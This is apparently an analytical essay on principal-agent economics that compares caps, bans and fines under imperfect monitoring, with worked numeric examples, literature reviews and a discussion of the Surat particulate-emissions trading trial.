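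Average bias and uncertainty have the same effect on the best cap, since only b̄² + σ² enters the formula, but they affect the loss differently. If the bias is certain to be 0.35, the best cap leaves a loss of 0.065. If it is 0.15 or 0.55 with equal chances, the average is still 0.35 but the loss is only 0.062. The loss is lower because the cap limits the damage when the bias is large, and when the bias is small the principal gets a better agent than it expected. In the symmetric cases that Bergemann and colleagues study, a little more uncertainty helps the principal whenever the best cap is below twice the average bias. I would not give this result much weight as advice, since it depends on squared losses and on a cap that never fails.

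### Forbidding outside activities

A constraint can also apply to something other than the act the principal cares about. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, conclude that an employer should give employees more freedom to pursue personal business the more their pay depends on their results.

Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth 20 to the employer. The employee could instead spend that hour on an errand worth 5 to him, a private client worth 15 or a sick child worth 25. If he receives 80% of what he produces, an hour of work earns him 16, so he ignores the errand and the client without being told to. At 40%, the hour earns him 8, so he sees the client instead. This wastes 5, so the employer should forbid private clients but need not mention errands. At 10%, the hour earns him 2, and the employer should forbid both. The employer should never forbid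 him to look after the child, because that is worth more than the work, and can account for this freedom when setting the salary.

Which of these cases applies depends on how well the employer can measure the work. If the measure is noisy, pay that depends on it exposes the employee to luck, and a risk-averse employee wants compensation for that. MIT Sloan reports that Holmström advises basing a manager's pay less on performance the harder the manager's effort is to measure. So the harder the main task is to measure, the weaker the pay incentive should be and the longer the list of forbidden activities. An employer may have strict rules about personal calls only because it cannot tell good work from bad, even if the calls do little harm.

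One of the clearest reasons to use a constraint under imperfect monitoring is that compliance can be easier to observe than effort. An employer can't see effort, but it can often see whether someone is at his desk. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from models narrowly about pay for performance to models in which employees have several tasks and firms make extensive use of instruments other than money.

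### What a constraint needs in order to work

The models above assume that the agent stays inside the permitted set. Bergemann and colleagues represent a forbidden action as one with a reward of minus infinity. This is equivalent to an unlimited fine with a detection probability of one and a false-alarm probability of zero. They accordingly classify caps as mechanisms in which the principal measures the action exactly but does not observe the state.

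In practice, the principal can get close to this by physically blocking the act, or by forbidding an act that is easy to see and punishing breaches. A rule against second jobs is of the second kind, and it works only if the employer would nearly always find out. If the employer would find out only six times in ten, the rule acts as a fine, and the minimum fine from the incentive constraint applies.

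The principal must also be able to specify in advance which acts are dangerous. This is easy when actions differ only in amount and more is worse, as with spending, but harder on a building site. Suppose the principal prevents the builder from skipping the drying time, but the builder can still dry the plaster with a heater, which cracks it. Using the heater gains the builder 8 and causes the principal a loss of 40. The ban then moves the builder from a shortcut worth 10 to him to one worth 8, and the principal is no better off in harmful periods.

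The principal can list the allowed acts and forbid everything else, rather than list the forbidden ones. This blocks harmful acts that the principal did not foresee, but it also blocks useful ones. Which list is better depends on whether the unforeseen acts are mostly harmful or mostly useful, which is hard to judge in advance.

### Constraints that leak

Suppose the foreman's cap of 0.7 fails at random one time in five, and he then spends what he likes. The principal's average loss is 0.8 × 0.054 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.061. This is higher than the 0.054 when the cap always holds, but still clearly lower than the 0.09 under full freedom. The best cap is still 0.7, because what the foreman spends when the cap fails does not depend on the level at which it was set.

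Real leaks are seldom random, because people try harder to evade a limit the more it bothers them. Suppose the foreman can always evade the cap, but doing so adds 0.16 to his losses. Under a cap of 0.7, he evades it whenever the right amount is above 0.8, and the principal's loss rises to 0.063. The loss is the same for any cap between 0.3 and 0.9, because for each cheap repair that a tighter cap brings under control, an expensive one escapes. At a cap of 0.9, the foreman never finds evasion worthwhile, so the principal gets the same result with no effort wasted on evasion. In this example, a principal that responded to evasion by tightening the cap would gain nothing and cause more evasion.

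A barrier is also less effective when the builder can try more than once. If it stops his shortcut nine times in ten, and he can try once per period at no cost, the two parties together lose 2.4 a period. If he can try five times, he gets through in 41% of periods and they lose 9.8. Unless somebody notices the failed attempts and stops him, a test that counts single attempts will make the barrier look much safer than it is.

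### How people react to being constrained

Constraints, like small fines, can weaken an agent's other reasons to comply. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game in which the principal could set a minimum performance before the agent chose what to do. In the medium-control version, the agent had 120 units of experimental money and decided how many to give to the principal, who received two for each one given. The principal could either require the agent to give at least 10 or leave the agent free to give any amount.

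A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and 10 when controlled, so control gains the principal 20. If an agent would have given 30 freely but gives only the required 10 when controlled, control costs the principal 40. With only these two kinds of agent, control would pay only if the selfish ones outnumbered the generous ones by more than two to one.

Most agents in the experiment gave less when the principal controlled them, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. The principal's payoff did not consistently rise or fall as the required minimum increased. This makes sense because a higher minimum forces selfish agents to give more and leaves generous ones less room to cut back.

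Later experiments confirmed the reaction but found it weaker. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a compulsory transfer of 10 and also found hidden costs, but subtitled their note "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four repetitions of the low and medium versions with 476 subjects. Hidden costs appeared again, but were usually too small to significantly undermine the effectiveness of control.

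The same subjects also answered a questionnaire about their motivation in imagined work situations, and their answers resembled those in the original study. To find out why, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 subjects, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits. People seem to show more resentment of control when doing so doesn't reduce their earnings, which is a reason to be careful with surveys on the subject.

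*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* reports similar evidence from outside the laboratory. Its field experiment, with data from nearly 3,000 households, found little support for negative effects of control in real labour markets. The workers returned favours, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did.

The hidden costs also depend on how the principal imposes a limit. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of control*, found smaller hidden costs when control did not single out one agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* likewise found that impersonal rules reduced them. A drying time that applies to every builder on the site should therefore cause less resentment than one the principal imposes on a single builder after watching him work.

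## When a fine beats a constraint and when it does not

In the running example, the ban costs the builder and the principal 3 a period between them. The minimum fine, 10/(d − α), leaves the useful shortcuts alone but burns money whenever the monitor flags the builder. In nine periods of ten he complies, and the monitor flags him with probability α. In the tenth he takes the useful shortcut, and it flags him with probability d. On average, the fine burns

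F(0.9α + 0.1d)

a period. With d = 0.6 and α = 0.05 this is 18.18 × 0.105 = 1.91, so the fine beats the ban. More false alarms raise the cost twice over, because the builder pays more often and the fine has to be larger.

| False-alarm probability α | Minimum fine | Burned per period | Lost per period under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.67 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 18.18 | 1.91 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 20.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
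| 0.15 | 22.22 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 25.00 | 6.00 | 3 |

The ranking flips at α = 0.10. Even a monitor with no false alarms burns 1 a period, because it also flags useful shortcuts.

Setting the burned amount equal to 3 gives d = 6α, so the fine is better than the ban if a deviation is more than six times as likely to raise a flag as compliance is. The detection gap, d − α, is not enough to determine which is better. A monitor with d = 0.3 and α = 0.04 has a gap of only 0.26, but a fine based on it burns 2.54, so the fine is better. With d = 0.9 and α = 0.2, the gap is 0.7, but the fine burns 3.86, so the ban is better.

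The required ratio rises sharply as the shortcut becomes useful less often, so when good reasons for breaking a rule are very rare, leaving the act available is justified only if the monitor is excellent. If the shortcut is useful in one period out of five, a ratio of 3.5 is enough. If it is useful in one out of a hundred, the ban loses only 0.3 a period and the ratio has to exceed 51. With d at 0.6, the monitor could then wrongly flag at most 1.2% of compliant periods.

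The principal and the builder may prefer different options. The principal gains 0.5 a period from useful shortcuts under the fine and nothing under the ban, and the money burned in fines comes from the builder. A principal that owes the builder no compensation therefore prefers the fine at any error rate, as long as the fine deters. The builder gains 2.5 a period from useful shortcuts, so he prefers the ban once α passes 0.078.

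### When somebody receives the money

Suppose the fines go to a third party, collecting them costs nothing, and everyone is risk neutral. The fine is then a transfer from the builder to someone else, so it wastes nothing, while the ban still wastes 3 a period. The ranking of the two instruments therefore no longer reverses. At α = 0.5 the fine has to be 100, and the builder expects to pay 51 a period, mostly for things he did not do. He would want much higher wages to accept such a job, but wages are also a transfer.

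The flip returns when the fine is capped. If the builder has 25 to lose, the largest fine deters him only if 25 × (0.6 − α) is at least 10, so α can be at most 0.20. If he has 20 to lose, α can be at most 0.10.

As monitoring errors increase, a burned fine gets gradually worse, but a capped transfer fails abruptly. It gives the ideal result until the cap binds, and then the builder takes the shortcut in every period and the two parties lose 24 a period compared with a ban. A principal that is unsure of its monitor's error rate therefore has more reason to worry about the cap than about the loss from burning fines.

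### Weitzman's formula

With payments as transfers and monitoring left aside, Weitzman's choice between a price and an order depends on the authority's ignorance of costs. Suppose a factory cleans q units of water, at cost C and with benefit B to everyone else. The authority could order the quantity q̂ at which the expected marginal cost equals the expected marginal benefit. Near q̂,

marginal cost = C′ + a + C″(q − q̂)

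marginal benefit = B′ + B″(q − q̂).

Only the factory can see the cost shock a, which has mean zero and variance σ². C″ is positive because each further unit costs more to clean than the last, and B″ is negative because each further unit is worth less. At q̂, C′ equals B′.

If the authority offers the price C′ for each unit instead, the factory cleans until its marginal cost equals the price, which changes the quantity by −a/C″. Cleaning less when costs are high and more when they are low gains a²/(2C″) after paying for the change at the going price. The quantity now swings, though, and because benefits are curved the swings cost −B″a²/(2C″²). Averaging over the shock gives the advantage of the price over the order:

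Δ = σ²/(2C″) + σ²B″/(2C″²) = σ²(C″ + B″)/(2C″²).

The price is better when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve. Suppose the tenth unit costs 20 on average, marginal cost rises by 2 per unit, and a shock is equally likely to raise or lower the whole marginal cost curve by 4. At a price of 20, the factory cleans 8 or 12 units, while an order would make it clean 10. If marginal benefit falls by 1 per unit, the price is better by 2. If marginal benefit falls by 4 per unit, as it might near the point where a river becomes unfit for swimming, the order is better by 4.

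Uncertainty about benefits hurts both instruments equally, because the factory doesn't respond to news about benefits. Only uncertainty about costs therefore enters the formula, unless costs and benefits are correlated. If high costs tend to come with high benefits, a factory facing a price cleans less when cleaning matters most, which favors the order. The price gains when high costs tend to come with low benefits.

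The builder is a case of the second kind. He gains the most from a shortcut, 25, in the periods when it does the principal no harm, so a fine lets through exactly the shortcuts that should go ahead. This result depends on how his gains line up with the principal's losses. If the rare gain of 25 came with a loss of 60 to the principal, a ban would block no worthwhile shortcuts, while the minimum fine would let the worst ones through. A principal considering a fine has to ask whether the agent is most tempted to deviate when deviating does the least harm.

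Weitzman also noticed that quantity orders have an enormous advantage in his formula if benefits are sharply curved or marginal costs nearly flat, whereas prices have a very large advantage only under a narrow set of conditions. He thought planners unsure of the curves would often prefer quantities because fixing the quantity avoids very bad mistakes. Having many independent producers favours prices, since a common price shifts the work to whoever can do it cheaply. Storrøsten (2014) adds that if firms choose their own technology, the slopes of marginal benefits and costs are not enough to choose between prices and tradable quantities, because under prices firms choose technologies that exaggerate the swings in output.

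### Charging for the whole harm

The case for orders rests on a restriction that Kaplow and Shavell consider artificial in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002). In Weitzman's model, the authority must set a single price per unit of pollution, even if each further unit does more damage than the last. Kaplow and Shavell let the tax vary with the harm, so a factory that emits e units pays h(e), the harm it does. The factory then minimises the cost of control plus the harm, which is what the state wants.

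In the example where marginal benefit falls by 4 per unit, such a tax leads the factory to clean 9.33 units when costs are high and 10.67 when they are low. This is better than the order by 1.33, whereas the single price was worse than the order by 4. The state also needs to know only the harm to set this tax, not the likely costs as well, as it would for the best order or the best single price.

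If the harm is uncertain, the state can charge the expected harm. The result is no longer perfect, but Kaplow and Shavell prove that a benevolent dictator who knew the factory's costs but knew no more about the harm than the state does could do no better. An order is an extreme tax, zero up to the limit and prohibitive above it, so it cannot beat the best tax. When costs and harm are correlated, the best tax schedule changes but still does at least as well as the order.

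Kaplow and Shavell's reply is convincing about information on costs but weaker about monitoring. The tax can rise with harm only if the monitor measures how much harm was done, and a monitor that can only flag or not flag allows only one charge. Kaplow and Shavell also treat the tax as a transfer, as in the version of the running example where the fine beat the ban at every error rate, and they leave out administrative costs.

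When conduct can be measured on a scale, noise in the measurement may be a reason to prefer a tax to a limit. Suppose a gauge measures a factory's emissions with an error that averages zero. If the factory is risk-neutral and pays a fixed tax per unit of measured emissions, it expects to pay the same amount as it would with a perfect gauge. If the state instead punishes readings above a limit, a factory that emits exactly the limit is punished about half the time.

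Charges also give the principal information over time. With a tax, the state sees how much each factory emits and can infer its costs, but with an order it sees only the quantity it ordered. In the running example, the share of periods with a flag under the minimum fine is 0.05 + 0.55u, where u is the share of periods in which the shortcut is useful. A principal that sees flags in 10.5% of periods can work out that the shortcut is useful in about one period in ten, which it could not learn even from years of a ban.

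### Breaches that anyone can see

Weitzman's formula and Kaplow and Shavell's reply both assume that people pay what they owe. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, point out that someone has to check whether they do. In their example, a shop can avoid a higher tax on Sunday alcohol sales by recording them as Saturday sales, so an inspector has to go through the books. A ban on Sunday sales is easier to enforce because the inspector only has to drive past, and any neighbour can complain.

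In one model, an enforcer receives a reward A for each conviction and pays c to prove a case. Finding a breach of a ban costs nothing, but discovering an unpaid tax costs a further K. Some firms gain more from operating than the harm they do and others gain less, and closing the whole industry would be better than letting every firm operate. A ban closes the industry, while the best tax, which equals the harm, keeps open only the firms whose gains exceed it.

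Suppose each operating firm does harm of 3 and owes a tax of 3. Three firms in ten gain 5 from operating and the rest gain 1. A conviction is worth 10 to the enforcer, proof costs 2, discovering an unpaid tax costs 4, and the penalty for evasion is 12. In equilibrium, half of the operating firms evade the tax, and enforcers investigate a quarter of all operating firms. An evader therefore expects to lose 12/4 = 3, the same as the tax, so firms that gain only 1 close down whether they would have paid or evaded. Only the firms that gain 5 operate, which is the ideal allocation, worth 0.6 per firm, even though half of them evade the tax.

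If discovering an unpaid tax costs 9, investigation and proof together cost more than the reward, so nobody investigates, every firm operates, and society loses 0.8 per firm. A ban can still be enforced, and it reduces that loss to zero. Though crude, the ban does better than the tax whenever the reward is more than c but less than K + c. If the reward is less than c, neither instrument works.

Glaeser and Shleifer argue that raising the enforcer's reward, though it might seem simpler, also invites baseless cases and false convictions. Simple rules also make it possible for superiors to check what enforcers did. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that simple rules invite evasion too. When Mexico barred its banks from borrowing abroad, for example, the banks did so anyway through elaborate swap contracts.

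A ban on the builder's shortcut may make monitoring more accurate. Suppose the principal cannot physically prevent the shortcut but can close the site during drying hours, and passers-by report anyone working there with d = 0.95 and α = 0.01. Deterring even the shortcut worth 25 then takes a fine of 26.60. False alarms waste 0.27 a period in fines, and the ban also gives up useful shortcuts worth 3, so it costs 3.27 in total. The original fine, which relies on the worse monitor, costs more than the ban once that monitor's α exceeds 0.11.

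*Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement* (Montero, 2002) finds that prices and quantities work equally well if the regulator knows the cost and benefit curves and allows for the imperfect enforcement. If the regulator is unsure of the curves, imperfect enforcement favours quantities. Quantities then do better even when the two curves are equally steep, a case in which Weitzman's formula gives a tie.

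The factory example shows how this can happen. Suppose marginal benefit falls by 2 per unit, so that a price of 20 and an order to clean 10 units do equally well. The factory faces an expected fine of 22 for each unit it fails to clean under the order or evades tax on under the price. Since the tax is only 20, the factory pays it, and the outcome under the price is unchanged. Under the order, the factory cleans all 10 units when costs are low. When costs are high, the tenth unit costs 24 to clean, so the factory stops at 9 and risks the fine. Cleaning that unit would have cost 2 more than it was worth, so the weakly enforced order is better than the price by 1 on average. Weak enforcement gives the order some of the flexibility of a price, but only because the expected fine happens to be close to the value of cleaning.

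### Prices, sanctions and the moment to step in

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter divided charges into prices for permitted acts and sanctions for forbidden ones. A price rises smoothly with the activity, while a sanction makes the agent's costs jump when the agent violates a legal standard. Officials should therefore set prices if they can measure the harm but do not know the right level of the activity, and use sanctions if they know the right level but cannot measure the harm.

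Suppose the factory faces no cost shock and cleaning q units costs it q². If the state sets the price at 22 when it should be 20, the factory cleans 11 units when it should clean 10. Under a sanction for cleaning fewer than 10 units, the factory cleans exactly 10 whether the expected penalty is 110 or 200. But if the state mistakenly sets the standard at 11, the factory will clean 11 whenever the expected penalty exceeds 121.

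Any fine between 18.18 and 45.45 makes the builder behave ideally. It works as a sanction in harmful periods, deterring the shortcut, and as a price in useful ones, when he still takes it. At 18, just under the minimum, he takes the shortcut every time, and the two parties together lose 34.8 a period, including the burned fines. A principal unsure of its estimates should therefore set the fine well above the minimum, but a higher fine also burns more. With α at 0.05, a fine above 28.57 burns more than the ban loses, so the principal should choose the ban if its uncertainty about d and g requires a margin of more than about 57% above the minimum.

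In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell considered the related question of whether the state should make people pay for accidents afterwards or impose safety rules beforehand. He named four considerations. Liability is better if the people who create the risk understand it better than the regulator does. Rules are better if those people could not pay for the harm, or if victims would often fail to sue. Administrative cost usually favours liability, because legal proceedings start only after an accident. If one risky act in ten does harm, a system that waits for harm handles at most a tenth as many cases as one that examines every act.

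His 1993 article on the structure of law enforcement adds punishing dangerous acts as an option between liability and prevention. This needs smaller penalties than liability, but the state must be able to tell from the act that it was dangerous. Prevention is harder still, because the state must judge the danger before anything has happened.

### Rules on acts and rules on outcomes

The builder always knows when a period is useful, but agents often have only a forecast. A fine based on outcomes then punishes bad luck as well as bad conduct. *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2018) studies when a principal should limit what the agent does and when it should punish bad outcomes. Its main application is monetary policy, where a government can prescribe how the central bank sets interest rates or hold it to an inflation target.

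The foreman from the discussion of caps fits their model. The principal sees what he spends and later sees how much the repair needed. θ is the right amount minus its average. The foreman receives one of two equally likely forecasts of θ, and the forecast error has standard deviation σ. He wants to spend b more than the right amount. The principal cannot pay him for good decisions, but it can impose a punishment such as dismissal. This is even worse than a burned fine because it hurts the principal too.

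Under a rule on acts, the principal punishes spending above a limit. When the bias is large compared with the difference between the forecasts, the best limit is the average right amount. The foreman always spends exactly that, so the principal never has to punish him but also gets no use from his forecast. Loss in the model is half the squared error, so the average loss is half the variance of θ, however good the forecast is.

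Under a rule on outcomes, the principal punishes the foreman if he overspends by more than a set threshold. He can now follow his forecast, but he still aims too high by some amount κ. The best threshold is κ + σ²/κ. The principal could reduce κ to zero, but it would have to punish more often, and each punishment also hurts the principal.

Suppose θ has a variance of 1, the bias is 2, and punishment costs each party 10. The principal's losses are as follows.

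| Forecast error σ | Average overspend κ | Chance of punishment | Loss, rule on outcomes | Loss, rule on acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 2.3% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 4.0% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 6.9% | 1.42 | 0.50 |

The two rules do equally well when the forecast error is about 0.46, so judging the foreman by results is worthwhile only if he can predict almost four fifths of the variance in what repairs need.

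Halac and Yared prove that such a cutoff always exists under their assumptions, so the rule on outcomes is better if and only if the agent's information is precise enough. The required precision is higher for a more biased agent, because restraining him takes more frequent punishment. Harsher punishments lower the required precision. Raising the severity of punishment from 10 to 40 reduces the loss from the outcome rule at an error of 0.5 from 0.56 to 0.47, which makes it the better rule. The loss falls because the principal punishes much less often, which more than offsets the greater severity.

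The result also explains why the burning mattered so much for the builder. If punishment harmed only the agent and the principal ignored that harm, both kinds of rule could produce the principal's preferred behaviour at no loss to the principal, which would then have no reason to prefer either. The comparison depends on who bears the loss when a rule punishes an agent who did nothing wrong.

### A field trial in Surat

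Few field experiments have compared charges with limits. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran one with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported it in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (2025). They randomly assigned 318 large coal-burning plants in and around the city of Surat, placing 162 in a market for particulate emissions and leaving 156 under the existing rules.

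Those rules required plants to install pollution-control equipment and to keep the concentration of particulates in their chimney gas below a limit, typically 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Compliance with the two requirements differed as Glaeser and Shleifer's argument would suggest. Every plant had installed some device, which an inspector could see. About three in ten exceeded the concentration limit, which an inspector could check only by measuring the gas during a visit. Penalties could be severe, but the regulator kept them mostly for serious offences, so routine violators had little reason to fear them.

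In the market, the regulator capped the total mass that plants in the treatment group could emit, first at 280 tons a month and later at 170. It gave out 80% of the permits free and sold the rest at auction, and plants could trade them. After each period of four to six weeks, a plant without enough permits paid 200 rupees for each kilogram its permits didn't cover, twice the highest permit price allowed.

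The design addressed several problems that weaken fines. Devices in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and missing data counted against a plant at an increasingly punitive rate as the gaps grew. Each plant posted a deposit in advance, usually 200,000 rupees, and the regulator deducted fines from it. The fine was 200 rupees a kilogram, so that deposit covered a shortfall of one ton, about one plant's average monthly share of the final cap. Bids in the first period averaged 12.70 rupees a kilogram. At that price, a shortfall would have saved a plant money on average only if its chance of escaping the fine was better than 93%. The regulator also fined a couple of plants early on, which made the threat believable.

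Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the trial, 66% of plants had met the concentration standard, although that was a different obligation. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than those in the control group. Greenstone and colleagues use plants' bids to estimate their costs, and calculate that the market reduced the variable cost of abatement by 11% for the same total emissions. They estimate that the benefits of expanding the market would be at least 25 times the costs, mostly because cleaner air would prevent deaths.

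The 11% figure bears most directly on Weitzman's question. It comes from letting plants with expensive abatement pollute more than the old uniform limit allowed, while others cut back and sold their permits. The regulator did not need to know which plants had expensive abatement.

The fall in emissions is weaker evidence about the effect of charges themselves, because the treatment plants also faced a stricter limit. The regulator had tried to match the cap to the existing rules, but it turned out stricter, and the regulator tightened it further when permits proved cheap. The treatment plants also faced automatic penalties based on continuous measurement, while the control plants had occasional inspections. An earlier randomised trial found that installing the measuring devices alone did not change emissions. Under the existing rules, only samples that inspectors took in person could justify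 a penalty, so the new readings had no consequences. The permit trial is therefore evidence that measurement combined with predictable fines works better than limits that the regulator seldom enforces. It did not compare fines with a constraint that plants could not break.

Greenstone and colleagues describe an older market in Chile that regulated boiler capacity because the authorities could not monitor emissions well. A plant therefore got no credit for running a filter or changing its fuel, even though most particulate abatement happens after the fuel has burned. The market eventually disbanded after natural gas became cheaper, many plants switched to it, and boiler capacity became an even worse guide to pollution.

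## Using a limit and a charge together

The market in Surat combined a limit on total emissions with a fine for plants that exceeded their permits. Such combinations are useful because limits and charges have different weaknesses. If the fine for skipping some of the drying time already takes everything the builder has, a larger fine can't keep him from skipping all of it and ruining the wall. But the principal may be able to prevent this directly, for example by sending the paint a day after the plastering. The fine then only has to deter the builder from skipping some of the drying time in ordinary periods, and he can still take useful shortcuts.

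### Permits with a charge and a subsidy

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines pollution permits with two payments. A firm pays a charge for each unit it emits beyond what its permits cover, and receives a smaller subsidy for each permit it leaves unused.

In the factory example from the comparison of prices and orders, ordering 10 units is better than setting a price of 20 when marginal benefit falls by 4 per unit. Suppose the state keeps the 10-unit target in that case, but charges the factory 22.67 for each unit it falls short and pays it 17.33 for each unit beyond. When costs are high, the factory stops at 9.33 units, where marginal cost is 22.67. When costs are low, it cleans 10.67. These are the ideal amounts, and the gain over the order is 1.33, the same as from a tax equal to the harm.

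The result is perfect only because the example has two shocks and the state chose the two rates to fit them. If the shock raised costs by 2 instead of 4, the factory would clean 10 units when 9.67 would be best. That mistake would cost 0.33, compared with 1.33 under a fixed price of 20.

When many firms trade permits, the price of a permit cannot rise above the charge, because firms would rather pay the charge, and it cannot fall below the subsidy, because firms would rather keep their permits and collect the subsidy. If cleaning is unexpectedly expensive, the price reaches the charge and total emissions rise above the number of permits. Ordinary permits are the special case with a prohibitive charge and no subsidy, and a pure price is the special case where the charge equals the subsidy, so the best mixed scheme can't be worse than either. In Surat, the charge was nearly 16 times the average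 bid in the first period, so it enforced the cap rather than relaxing it.

Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, study prices that rise in steps. They find that, under particular conditions, the best number of steps is infinite, so the marginal price rises along a straight line. A rising price makes better use of what firms know about their costs. But firms no longer all face the same marginal price, so a given amount of cleaning costs more in total.

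### When a burned charge is worth adding to a cap

These payments are transfers. If the charge is burned instead of transferred, it has to prevent more loss than it causes. In *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, Amador and Bagwell (2013) let the principal attach a burned charge, such as paperwork that serves no other purpose, to any permitted action. They assume that the charge reduces the principal's payoff by as much as the agent's, as it would if the principal were maximizing their joint welfare.

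Suppose the foreman's bias is 0.1, so the best plain cap on his spending is 0.9. To make him spend 0.05 less on every repair, the principal would have to charge him 0.1 for each unit above the cheapest repair. This would burn 0.05 on average and reduce the principal's loss from overspending by only 0.0075. The charge burns so much because a foreman with an expensive repair pays it on every unit up to the amount he spends. The cap restrains spending on expensive repairs without burning anything.

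Burning becomes worthwhile if mistakes matter much more to the principal than to the foreman. If the principal's loss from each mistake is multiplied by k while the foreman's loss stays the same, Amador and Bagwell's conditions imply that a plain cap is best as long as k is at most 2.

| k | Best scheme | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the best plain cap | Loss with the best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
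| 1 | Cap at 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 2 | Cap at 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 4 | Free up to 0.7, then a rising charge | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| 10 | Free up to 0.1, then a rising charge | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.063 |

For k = 4, the charge on spending a above 0.7 is (a − 0.7)²/2. On a repair that needs 0.75, the foreman would spend 0.85 under the plain cap, but with the charge he spends 0.80 and pays 0.005. On a repair that needs 1, the plain cap would limit him to 0.90, but with the charge he spends 0.97 and pays 0.036. The charge improves both decisions, but at k = 4 it wastes over half of what it saves.

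*Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2017) also finds that money burning is more likely when the principal is more sensitive to the action than the agent. The paper connects this with the impression that large organisations are more bureaucratic. A high minimum wage can have a similar effect. If an employer has to pay more than it would take to attract workers, it can impose tedious controls without losing them. The controls waste the benefit of the extra pay, leaving the workers no better off than they would be elsewhere.

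Amador and Bagwell apply their theory to trade agreements, in which governments agree on permitted tariffs before they know how hard their own industries will press for protection. They give conditions under which the best agreement is a plain cap with no money burning. World Trade Organization members do commit to maximum tariffs, and often charge less. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the caps. If governments could compensate one another in money without losing too much of it in the transfer, they could improve on a plain cap.

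### A limit backed by the heaviest punishment

Ninety-two countries had fiscal rules in 2015, such as limits on deficits or debt, compared with seven in 1990. According to the International Monetary Fund, governments keep to the limits only about half the time. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, ask how society should set a limit that the government can break. In their model, the government wants to borrow more than society would like, and only the government knows how urgent the spending is. Society can punish the government, but only up to a maximum, and the punishment hurts society as well.

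The best rule in their model is a deficit limit with no penalty for staying within it and the heaviest available penalty for exceeding it. Milder penalties are feasible, but they harm society more than the added discipline helps it. This is consistent with the foreman's rising charge, because society and the government in the model disagree about how much present spending is worth but are equally sensitive to everything else, which corresponds to k = 1. If the punishment hurt only the government, a range of milder penalties could produce society's ideal outcome.

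The difficult choice is between a loose cap that the agent always obeys and a tight one that he sometimes breaks. Suppose the foreman's bias is 0.3 and the heaviest punishment imposes a loss of 0.16 on both him and the principal. He breaks any cap that is more than 0.4 below what he wants to spend. He would break the ideal cap of 0.7 on the fifth of repairs that need more than 0.8, and the principal would lose 0.095 on average. He always obeys a cap of 0.9, which reduces the principal's average loss to 0.063. With a punishment of 0.36, he would always obey the ideal cap too, and the average loss would be 0.054.

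In that example the principal should loosen the limit until the foreman always obeys it. But suppose one repair in twenty is an emergency that needs 2. A limit that he obeys even in emergencies has to be at least 1.9, which doesn't constrain him on ordinary repairs. The best such limit is 2, with which the principal loses 0.086. If the limit stays at 0.9, the foreman breaks it in every emergency and takes the punishment, but the principal loses only 0.073. The limit of 2 becomes better once emergencies make up about a tenth of repairs.

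Halac and Yared find a similar condition. Under the best rule, the government breaks the limit in equilibrium after large enough shocks if and only if the available penalties are weak and such shocks are relatively unlikely. A breach is then an expected drawback of a tight limit and need not mean that the rule has failed. If penalties are heavier, the best limit is tighter and breaches are rarer. If the need for spending rises generally, the best limit is looser.

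A single limit is not always best. In the emergency example, the principal could reduce the loss to 0.060 by also permitting spending of exactly 2, because nobody with an ordinary repair would want to spend that much. Halac and Yared exclude such cases with a condition on the distribution of shocks and show that without it the best rule may take another form.

### A developer who learns in private

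Although the principal in these models does not know what the agent has seen, it knows what the agent could have seen and how likely each possibility was. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) drop that assumption in *Robust Technology Regulation*. A developer works on a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, such as a new financial product or a larger AI model, and may learn about it along the way. The regulator sees how far development has gone, but does not know what the developer has learned, how fast the developer learns, or whether the developer learns anything.

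The model rests on several assumptions:

- Both parties begin with the same belief about the chance that the technology is beneficial.
- Nobody can undo development, so the developer only decides when to stop.
- At any given belief, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because it bears less of the harm or minds risk less. Each party has a best level, which rises with optimism, and its payoff falls on either side of that level.
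- The regulator's charge can depend on the level reached but not on whether the technology proves harmful, since this may emerge too late.
- The developer can decline to take part.

The regulator finds the lowest payoff each scheme could give under any way of learning, and chooses the scheme for which this payoff is highest.

Suppose the technology is beneficial with probability 0.8 and harmful otherwise. The developer gains 1 per level of development if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 per level if it is harmful, so its expected payoff is 0.6 per level. The regulator has the same gains and losses, but also loses 0.5l² if development reaches level l and the technology is harmful. Before anyone learns more about the technology, the regulator's expected payoff from level l is 0.6l − 0.1l².

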